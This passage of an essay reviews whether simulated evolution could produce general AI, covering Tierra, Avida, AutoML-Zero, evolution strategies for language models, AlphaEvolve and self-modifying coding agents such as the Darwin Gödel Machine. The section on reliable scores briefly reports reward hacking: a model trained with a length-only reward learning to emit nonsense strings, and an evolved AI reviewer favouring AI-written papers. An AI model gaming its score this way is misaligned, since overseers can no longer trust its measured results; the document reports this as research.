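A conference report on the Dutch literary site Neerlandistiek (2024) describes the theorem as applying "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method relies on such assumptions. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumption that a useful visual pattern can appear anywhere in an image. Nobody has proved that suitable assumptions exist for human-like cognition, and Guerzhoy did not claim to. But his objection defeats the proof as it stands, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour.

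### Byrnes's argument for human design

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, made a more practical objection. He distinguished an outer algorithm, which does the searching, from the inner algorithm that it finds. Evolution was an outer algorithm, and the brain's way of learning was the inner algorithm it found. Byrnes expected people to build general AI, but he doubted that they would do so by having a search design most of its learning algorithm, leaving the programmers with no idea how it learns.

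Byrnes thought automated search is best at designing things that run quickly and are very complicated. An image classifier, for example, can process thousands of pictures a second, and no programmer could write down all the information it needs about the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and they rest on fairly simple ideas, such as gradient descent or the expectation that things seen before will appear again. People can think of such ideas, so Byrnes expected them to write the learning algorithm and let it learn the complicated facts.

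Slow tests make the search worse. A child needs years to build up common sense, and Byrnes guessed that an early general AI would need at least weeks or months for each run. A search that waits this long for each score would collect only dozens of bits, enough to adjust a few settings in a design people had already worked out. Programmers would also lose patience and start debugging the design themselves. This argument is convincing if only a few runs happen at a time. The limit that Hledík and colleagues proved grows with the number of candidates, so 10,000 parallel runs could in principle provide thousands of bits, but this would require the money for 10,000 of the most expensive training runs in existence.

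One reader objected in the comments that searches had already found learning rules, including one that rediscovered a standard reinforcement learning method. Byrnes replied that people had written nearly all the surrounding code and had deliberately included that method among the possibilities. By his count, the search supplied at most 104 bits of information.

Another objection was that gradient descent had already found a kind of learning algorithm, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could perform a new task after reading a few examples. Byrnes accepted this up to a point, but he thought it was the wrong kind of algorithm for general AI, partly because GPT-3 could work with only a limited amount of text and could not keep building up knowledge. That reply is weaker now than in 2021, because some later models accept hundreds of thousands of words at once, while GPT-3 could take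 in about 1,500.

Byrnes also expected an algorithm found by search to run more slowly, perhaps by orders of magnitude. If the inner algorithm needed to sort a list and the programmers didn't know that, the network would have to imitate sorting with matrix multiplication. A commenter guessed instead that one well-chosen design could run almost any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold slowdown, but neither of them had measured it.

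Byrnes said in the comments that, for all he knew, general AI might be only a few more outer-loop searches away, although he doubted it.

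## What has simulated evolution produced from simple beginnings?

Byrnes expected programmers, not searches, to design a general AI's learning algorithm. Since about 1990, researchers have tested how much a search can do when it starts with only one program that copies itself, a network of random numbers, or an empty program.

### Self-copying programs

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He placed it in Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, and let it multiply. The copies shared the processor's time, and some of their instructions changed at random. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted the oldest programs, and it deleted error-prone ones sooner. Ray gave the programs no task or score, but those that copied themselves faster became more common.

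Shorter programs soon appeared, since they take less time to copy. Some, with only 45 instructions, were parasites that had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Programs that resisted the parasites followed, and then programs that took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. In other runs, independent programs shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for Ray's original.

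Ray had planned none of these innovations, but each was a way to copy faster or to live off other programs, because nothing else helped a program spread in Tierra. He later ran a version across a network of computers, hoping for a burst of new forms like the Cambrian explosion of animals about 540 million years ago, but none occurred.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a world similar to Tierra but one that gives programs extra processor time for performing logical functions on numbers. They rewarded nine functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The rewards rose with difficulty, from doubling a program's speed for the easiest functions to multiplying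 it by 32 for EQU.

Each population had 3,600 programs, all descended from one that could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a reward for EQU alone. EQU evolved in none of these 50 populations, although the populations tested more programs on average (21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the first experiment).

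The simpler functions mattered because programs could reuse their parts. EQU still evolved when Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for any one simpler function, so no single one was essential. In one population they traced, the line of descent reached EQU after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. One harmful mutation destroyed a simpler function, and the next mutation combined with that one to produce EQU.

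The control is the most useful part of this study for anyone who hopes to evolve general AI. Running nearly twice as many attempts did not make up for the missing rewards. The researchers knew which functions were simpler than EQU and could reward them, but nobody has a comparable list of simpler functions for general intelligence.

Once a program in Avida performs all nine functions, it can gain only by running or copying itself more efficiently. The experiments with Tierra and Avida therefore don't support the conclusion Zare (2026) draws from them in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, that evolution works in computers "with the same creative force" as in biology.

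### Why these worlds stop producing novelty

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. Life on Earth appears to have done this for billions of years, but artificial worlds usually produce a burst of innovation and then little more.

Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that competition between simulated organisms hasn't set off the endless arms race researchers often hoped for because they design the nonliving environment by hand and it stays the same. Programs that practise Go against themselves become extremely good at Go, but that practice will never teach them to drive or write poetry. On Earth, organisms also change the environment for one another, which biologists call niche construction. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air.

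A fitness function can cause levelling off too, because a population that has reached the top score has nothing left to gain. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested what happens without one. Her organisms must stay within physical limits, such as an energy requirement that rises with genome length. Among those that do, survival depends on how they compare in energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions. A controller adjusts the limits to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and an archive reintroduces old genomes when novelty runs low.

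Sharma tested whether simulated evolution stays active and whether it is open-ended. She counts evolution as active if at least a tenth of the changes to genomes last more than 500 generations. It is open-ended only if the organisms also keep getting more complex, which she measured by how hard it is to compress a description of them. Evolution stayed active in seven of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, but complexity levelled off in all seven, at a score of 140 to 155. None of her experiments has met the standard for open-endedness.

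It is debatable whether this is evolution without a fitness function, since comparing organisms on three measures is still a way of scoring them. Much of the activity also depended on machinery Sharma had designed. When she removed either the controller or the archive, the failure rate rose from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent.

She then tested niche construction by letting organisms release a long-lasting chemical. In 10 of the 20 runs, they spent the energy to release it but no chemical appeared. Complexity ended at zero in both groups, which didn't differ because the organisms never responded to the chemical. Unless Sharma changed the scale, neither group came close to the earlier ceiling, so the experiment could hardly show whether niche construction would lift complexity above it. She now plans to let the physical laws of her worlds evolve as well.

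*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) removed a different limit, the number of possible organisms. Its world is a grid of cells that are either empty or one of many types, and any connected cluster of cells counts as an organism. A hash function, which turns any pattern into a fixed but effectively arbitrary number, gives each cluster a score. In each contest, the computer picks two occupied cells at random, and the cluster with the higher score is copied over the other, with some errors. Because clusters can be any size, one with a higher score may always exist.

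Horiguchi and Sayama measured the size of the clusters and counted how many different patterns had copied themselves. On grids up to 300 cells wide, new patterns kept appearing for 20,000 steps, but typical clusters stayed at two or three cells. On wider grids, a single cluster often grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over nearly all the copying. This happened in 50 to 70 per cent of runs on grids between 320 and 400 cells wide.

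Neither outcome is much like the evolution of complex animals. The earlier experiments in the series used 1,000 types of cell, which allow four million different two-cell patterns and 20 billion three-cell ones. A world can therefore produce new patterns for a very long time without producing anything more complicated. The giant clusters, meanwhile, won because of their size. If *N* cells are occupied, a cluster of *s* cells takes part in a contest with probability

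1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)²

With 10,000 occupied cells, this is 0.04 per cent for a cluster of two cells and 2 per cent for a cluster of 100, so the larger cluster gets about 50 times as many chances to copy itself. Horiguchi and Sayama acknowledge that size is only a crude measure of complexity. A hash function gives similar patterns unrelated scores, so this world lacks the structure that Baum thought evolution exploited.

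Some researchers now ask AI models to keep changing a simulation's goal. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) had one model propose new targets, which produced only a small gain in visual novelty.

### Networks that began as random numbers

Other researchers skip the simulated ecology and evolve a neural network for a chosen task. The best-known example is the 2017 work on evolution strategies by Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI. Besides the walking humanoid, they trained networks to play Atari video games from screen images, starting from random parameters. After an hour on 720 processor cores, the networks played about as well as those trained for a day with a leading gradient-based method. The evolved networks did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

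The evolved networks needed three to ten times as much experience of the games as networks trained with gradients, but each attempt took less computation because there were no gradients to calculate. On some games, the random starting networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, and small changes to their parameters made no difference to the score. Salimans and colleagues had to add a step that normalised the signals inside the network before the search could make progress.

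The result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that random changes could train networks with far more parameters than many people had thought possible, but those networks were tiny by present standards and each could play only one game. People designed the networks' layers, and the search only adjusted the parameters.

### Evolving the rules of learning

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) let evolution choose the design and the learning method as well. Each candidate is a short program with three parts. Setup stores initial values, Predict calculates an answer for an example, and Learn changes the stored values using the correct answer. The instructions are mathematical operations such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. To score a candidate, the computer runs Predict and Learn on a set of training examples, then runs Predict alone on new ones.

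The search repeatedly picks ten programs at random from the population, copies the best of them, sometimes with a mutation, and removes the oldest program. A mutation can add or delete an instruction, change what an instruction reads or writes, or replace a whole part with random instructions.

Good programs were extremely rare. Even after Real and colleagues had restricted the search to the necessary operations, only one random program in ten million did better than a hand-written one at just fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

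In an experiment by Real and colleagues, simulated evolution produced a small neural network together with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent in a network with several layers. When they scored programs on a single task, the winner had the right parameters written into it, but when they used 100 tasks that each required different parameters, the winner could learn them.

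The main experiment began with empty programs and used pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A program might have to tell cats from trucks, for example. Real and colleagues ran 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the speeds they report, that is enough to test about 10 to 40 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 such experiments, the evolved program did better than a hand-designed network with two layers. They then tuned the best one and compared it with two hand-designed methods, which they had tuned with the same amount of computation:

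| Images | Linear method | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| House numbers | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Clothing | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

These are percentages of correct answers with only two categories, so guessing would score about 50. By 2020 the best deep networks were over 99 per cent correct on CIFAR-10 with all ten categories. The programs in AutoML-Zero could not have matched them, because there was no practical way to build convolution, the technique behind most successful image networks of the 2010s, from the instructions available.

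Evolution also adapted programs to the amount of training they received. When Real and colleagues started from the evolved neural network and allowed only a short period of training, all 30 experiments produced programs that made smaller and smaller adjustments as they learned, a technique machine learning engineers also use. With ten times as much training, only three of 30 experiments produced it.

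The search used little computation compared with recent AI training. If each core did 10^10 useful FLOP/s, one five-day experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly ten million times less than Grok 4's training. A larger search might well go further, but it is hard to say how much, because programs become rarer as they get longer.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a learning rule with much broader uses. The rule was for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It was a separate neural network that took in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, then produced targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learned with this rule in different games, and the researchers adjusted the rule to increase the agents' rewards.

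The researchers adjusted the learning rule mainly by gradient descent, calculating how a small change to the rule would affect the agents after several rounds of learning. So although the search used a population of agents, it was not purely evolutionary. It worked better than earlier searches of this kind. A rule found on 57 Atari games beat the published hand-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. A second rule, found on 103 games and other simulated environments, did even better on unfamiliar ones.

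Oh and colleagues still supplied much of the system, including the agents' networks, the network that served as the rule, and some standard quantities, such as a prediction of future reward. But they also had the agents make predictions with no fixed meaning, and the search produced a rule that used them.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune proposed combining such searches into one system that would produce general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as humans). He contrasted this with the "manual approach", in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone must then combine them. He listed dozens of known building blocks, from memory systems to planning algorithms, and thought combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

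An AI-generating algorithm would learn these things instead. Clune divided the work into three searches, which he called pillars:

- a search for network architectures, meaning how many parts a network has and how they connect;
- a search for learning algorithms, like those of AutoML-Zero and Oh and colleagues;
- a search for environments in which an agent can learn, including the order in which it meets them and the rewards it gets there.

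He gave two reasons to expect this to work. Evolution has already produced intelligence this way, and learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. In computer vision, for example, people once wrote the code for detecting edges and textures, but from about 2012, networks that learned everything from data did better. He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He also accepted that natural evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation".

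His first reason is open to Shulman and Bostrom's objection about observation selection effects. His second is stronger, but in the examples people also chose what the systems learned from and how to score them.

Clune considered the search for environments the least studied and probably the hardest of the three. The obvious method, choosing environments that make agents more intelligent, requires a test of intelligence that works at every stage. In an example he borrowed from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone who bred bacteria for their performance on IQ tests would get nowhere because all of them would score zero. A test can also lead to the wrong choices. Centuries ago, rewarding devices that heated food slightly faster would have been a poor way to pursue a microwave oven, because the invention came out of work on radar.

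In 2019, Clune, Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it sometimes moves a walker to a different course. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. However, the courses could contain only rough ground, gaps, stumps and steps, so POET could never produce a world that required language or tools.

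Newer systems can generate much more varied worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text description into a realistic three-dimensional scene that an agent can move through. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used Genie 3 to train an agent that sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model, scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent then trained on these scored attempts.

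The researchers trained the agent in urban scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, which it had not practised. Most of these tasks only required the agent to find its way to something. The SIMA Team called the experiment a "preliminary working example" and reported that the agent still had a short memory and struggled with long tasks.

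This is only part of Clune's third pillar, because the researchers divided a fixed set of worlds into training and test scenes. In another experiment, in the video game ASKA, Gemini chose new tasks to suit the agent's weaknesses, but the world stayed the same. SIMA 2 also did not have a simple beginning, since it is a version of Gemini with additional training on recordings of people playing games. Two Gemini models without that training completed only 3 and 7 per cent of the tasks in the games and simulations used to train SIMA 2.

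### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that experiments in simulated evolution have created much knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he considers robots that supposedly evolved the ability to walk. Before the evolution starts, a programmer chooses the robot's body, its basic commands and the ways its program can vary. Deutsch thinks those choices may already contain the knowledge of how to walk, leaving evolution to do little more than fill in the details. He suggests testing this by removing the programmer's contribution, for example by using a robot and commands that nobody designed for walking.

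Tierra partly supports his view. Ray designed its language so that programs would often still work after a mutation and could run any nearby code that matched a certain pattern, including code belonging to other programs. This made it easy for parasites to appear, though Ray hadn't intended them.

AutoML-Zero is a better test, because Real and colleagues published their complete list of 65 operations and the subset they allowed in each experiment. In the experiment that produced backpropagation, they allowed only 14, all of which people use to build and train a two-layer network. They also fixed the length of each part. Predict had three instructions with three operations to choose from, and Learn had nine instructions with eight. That leaves

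3³ × 8⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁹

possible sequences of operations for those two parts. With the 58 operations allowed in the main experiment, there would have been

58¹² ≈ 10²¹

The choice of operations therefore made this part of the search about 400 billion times smaller, which is equivalent to 39 bits of information. The training examples also came from networks of the same design, so such a solution was sure to exist. The search still had to find what each instruction should read and write, but Deutsch could fairly say that people had supplied most of the answer.

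His objection is less convincing for the main experiment, which started with empty programs of no fixed length. Real and colleagues also chose the operations by a general rule, which was to include mathematics that people typically learn by the end of high school and leave out calculus and anything specific to machine learning.

Even so, the list reflects some human bias. One of its operations multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another, which is how gradient descent turns errors into changes to a layer of a network. The division into Setup, Predict and Learn also provides the basic idea of learning from corrected examples. Real and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. They also had to do some later work by hand, such as finding which numbers in an evolved program needed tuning for a new set of images.

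But the best program contained things that were not in the list. For example, it adds up every version of its parameters from training and uses the total to make its final predictions. Each time Predict finishes, it replaces the current parameters with the total. During training, Learn immediately puts the current ones back, but Learn doesn't run during the test, so the total stays in place. Researchers already knew that averaging parameters this way can help, but nobody had written it into the program.

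Deutsch is right that the programmers contributed a lot, since they chose a language in which useful learning algorithms are short. But if he means that the search contributed nothing, he is wrong, because it found one of those algorithms. The programmers contributed mathematics and general principles of learning, and they didn't have to know the brain's detailed mechanisms.

Oh and colleagues' rule is the most general result that did not start from a model trained on human writing, but it is very far from general AI. The rule is a method of learning, so every new agent begins with no knowledge and may need many millions of steps to master a single video game. Mastering one game doesn't enable an agent to hold a conversation, prove a theorem or plan a journey, and the agent usually needs more training even to play another game. SIMA 2's ability to hold a conversation comes from Gemini.

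## What does evolutionary search achieve with large language models?

Large language models, trained by gradient descent on human writing, give simulated evolution a much better starting point than random numbers or an empty program. Some researchers use evolution to adjust the parameters of a trained model. Others leave the parameters alone and use the model to propose changes to a program, keeping only the changes that pass an automatic test.

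### Evolution strategies on trained models

Developers usually adapt a trained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. If a computer can check the answers, they mostly use reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, and gradient descent makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. PPO and GRPO are two standard methods.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 randomly changed copies of the model in each round. The method had seemed unworkable at this size because the number of random changes needed to estimate the gradient accurately grows with the number of parameters.

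Their main test was the Countdown task, in which a model has to combine some numbers into a target. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the methods used the same number of training examples, and evolution strategies did best on every model. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them, with the better of two settings for GRPO:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
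|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A later comparison, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested two models and found that evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it. Abdi and colleagues thought the disagreement with the first study might come from differences in how the two teams implemented GRPO, chose its settings or scored the results. They also found that the evolved models lost more of their earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports that Abdi and colleagues attributed this loss to larger updates that changed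 more of the parameters. It seems safest to conclude that evolution strategies can roughly match reinforcement learning at fine-tuning, and that their advantage in the first study may not hold up.

### EGGROLL

Every copy in this method needs its own random number for every parameter, and a chip spends most of its time moving these numbers in and out of memory. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found a cheaper way to generate the noise, which they called EGGROLL. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, EGGROLL in its simplest form draws a random list *a* of *m* numbers and a random list *b* of *n* numbers, then sets

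change to the entry in row *i* and column *j* = σ × *a*_i × *b*_j

where σ controls the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but the two lists contain only 8,192 numbers. The copies can also share the main calculation, with a small correction for each. At large population sizes this made training over a hundred times faster.

The shortcut costs very little accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out the error for the case where the score changes in proportion to the parameters. If the computer tests N random changes, each in both directions, the expected squared error of the estimated slopes is

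(*mn* + 1 + 2(*m* + *n* + 1)) / N

times the squared size of the true slopes. The term 2(*m* + *n* + 1) comes from the shortcut, and it adds less than 0.1 per cent for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35 per cent with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. The largest model's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 7 to 33 per cent after 12 hours on 32 chips. But RWKV models suit EGGROLL unusually well because they need little memory for each answer. In the Countdown test, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design, the two methods performed about equally.

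Kaya and Hashemi have since improved EGGROLL by trying each random change in one direction only and comparing its score with the average of the others, which halved the number of tests. In 29 hours, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 52.8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems with their version, compared with 44.7 per cent with the original.

### Why 30 copies are enough

The first study's results look impossible under Kaya and Hashemi's formula. With 30 random changes to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the squared error is about 560,000 times the squared size of the slopes, so nearly all of each update is noise.

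Evolutionary search probably works on large language models because, as Salimans and colleagues pointed out, only some directions of change in a model's parameters affect its score. When a trained model is learning a narrow task, few directions seem to matter, and noise in the rest does little harm. Hoy, Wang and Pan cite measurements that support this. The large model's earlier training by gradient descent produced this condition before evolution began.

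In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola reduced the search to a single round. They made random changes to a model's parameters, kept the versions that scored best and combined their answers by voting. For large models, this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Random changes to a small model had almost no chance of improving it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which the best 20 of 300 random versions of each model were retested on new grade-school mathematics problems. For 12 of the 18 models, at least one of these versions still beat the original, and on average a fifth of the 20 did.

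Some of these gains may not come from changing the parameters. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and added a random bias to its output scores, which makes some words more likely and others less. With the same kind of selection and voting, this did as well as changing the parameters, or better, on most reasoning tasks. They concluded that varied answers, selection and voting can account for the improvement.

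Evolution strategies also have to stay very close to the trained model. When Kaya and Hashemi increased the size of the random changes from 0.001 to 0.004, two smaller models lost 70 to 100 per cent of their average reward.

Sarkar and colleagues also tried evolving a language model from scratch. It had only six layers and used whole numbers throughout, which makes ordinary gradient descent difficult. With 1,048,576 copies per round, its prediction error fell to 3.40 bits per byte (roughly, per character). A Transformer of similar dimensions, trained by a plain form of gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. But the evolved model took about 180 times as many chip-hours, and neither result is good. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that knowing only the previous character of an English text leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one. The comparison is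 rough because the training text included more than plain English, but evolution is far from producing a useful language model by itself.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A trained model can propose changes to a program, so the search doesn't have to rely on random mutations, most of which would break the program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, a method that used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

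The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), two later studies that used it, describe how it works:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a starting program (often a naive one) and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
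2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model, Gemini in the original system, reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
4. The computer runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks highly enough, it joins the database. To preserve variety, the database can hold several separate populations, or keep the best program of each length or level of complexity.

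Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The procedure has the same structure as the pencil-and-paper evolution of *a* and *b*, except that a model trained on a great deal of code generates the mutations.

The most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The school method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

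Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and a faster version of one operation that cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. The approach doesn't depend on Google's software, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

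### Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user gives it. In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious system, a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

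The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system runs the copy on a programming test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later descendant may use its new feature.

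After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were sensible engineering, such as viewing selected lines of a file, or making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best. The language model inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same throughout.

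Earlier systems also kept the scoring method fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026) lets it evolve. The system evolves agents that do a task, such as writing code, alongside agents that judge the work. One judge scores all the work for a period while challengers are tested on examples whose correct verdicts are already known. If a challenger does better than the judge on those examples, it takes over at the end of the period, and the system erases every score that depended on the old judge.

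In a later revision, Iacob and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the DeepSWE programming benchmark. With Astra set to low reasoning effort, the best agent solved 82.1 per cent of the test problems. A similar search with a fixed score produced an agent that solved 75.0 per cent. The percentages reported for both systems' agents are all multiples of 1/28, so the test set may have had as few as 28 problems, in which case the best agent solved two more than the other.

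### Blind and guided mutation

Search guided by a language model needs far fewer candidates than search by random mutation. AutoML-Zero, which used random mutations, tested trillions of programs in each experiment. Novikov and colleagues said that thousands of proposals were enough for AlphaEvolve, and the Darwin Gödel Machine created 80 agents. These systems worked on different problems, so comparing the numbers gives only a rough idea of how much guidance helps.

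An improvement to a program may require 100 new characters, and a blind search could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, even with Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. A language model needs far fewer tests, largely because it has learned from human code which strings are valid and from human text which ones people use for a given purpose. If one in a hundred of its proposals is useful, a few hundred tests will probably be enough.

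Each test takes much more computation, though. AutoML-Zero used a few million FLOP per program. A language model with a billion parameters uses about 2 billion FLOP to generate one word or part of a word, and a Darwin Gödel Machine agent has to write thousands of words per test. Training the model adds far more.

Selection can have supplied only a little of the information in the final agents. Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on how much information evolving populations can accumulate. Under that limit, 80 candidates with one parent each can accumulate about 80 bits, enough to store ten typed characters, if selection is as strong as letting the fitter half reproduce. The limit wasn't designed for this kind of system, and the agents also learned from reading their test records, but most of the new code's content must have come from the language model.

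Experiments that remove parts of these systems show that the evolutionary loop matters as well. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they gave Gemini the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier successes, and when they used only a smaller language model to make the proposals. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with the original agent making all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. When they removed the archive, so that each agent could modify only the latest version, one bad change held back everything after it. None of these experiments removed the language model altogether, since nothing else in the systems can write a program.

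### The need for a reliable score

People still have to give a guided search a way to rank candidates, which can be hard even for mathematicians. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Any search method produces poor results if the score is a poor measure of the goal. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of about the right length. Without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, GRPO sometimes taught it to reply with short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies avoided this without the penalty, but the task required nothing more complicated than a short reply.

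The problem is more serious when no program can check the work. Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write scientific papers and had four AI reviewers judge the results. The average acceptance rate rose from 21.8 per cent with a fixed judge to 40.5 per cent with evolving ones. But one reviewer accepted 86 per cent of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5 per cent, so it is hard to know whether the papers were good. One evolved reviewer also accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, the researchers rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier one had accepted.

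Results on mathematical proofs call for similar caution. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, slightly ahead of the 4.07 scored by a system that people designed. That lead disappeared when the evolved grader was removed from the panel, leaving the evolved agent at 4.03 and the other system at 4.08. Evolved graders can make better use of reliable examples, but somebody still has to supply those examples, and nobody has such a collection for general intelligence.

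### Two readings of the results

One reading is that simulated evolution becomes feasible once a learned model guides it. This guidance cuts the number of candidates from trillions to thousands, the kind of reduction that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible. The search also finds things that nobody had put into the model, such as the method with 48 multiplications. On this view, people who rejected evolutionary search because it needed too much computation were assuming blind mutation, and their calculations don't apply to guided search.

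The other reading is that the learned model accounts for most of what these systems achieve. Tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent support this to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with different language models, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score by 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 10 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The results for GPT-6 Astra also support this reading. Evolved code improved its score from 68.8 to 82.1 per cent at low effort, but only from 83.0 to 85.7 at high effort, so most of the benefit disappeared when the model was allowed to reason for longer.

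For general AI, the second reading fits the evidence better. In the successful experiments, gradient descent had already produced a model with broad abilities, and evolutionary search then improved its performance on tasks with a clear score. Natural selection had no such model to start from, so these results provide little evidence about whether a computer could repeat what natural selection did, though they suggest that engineers may not need to repeat it.

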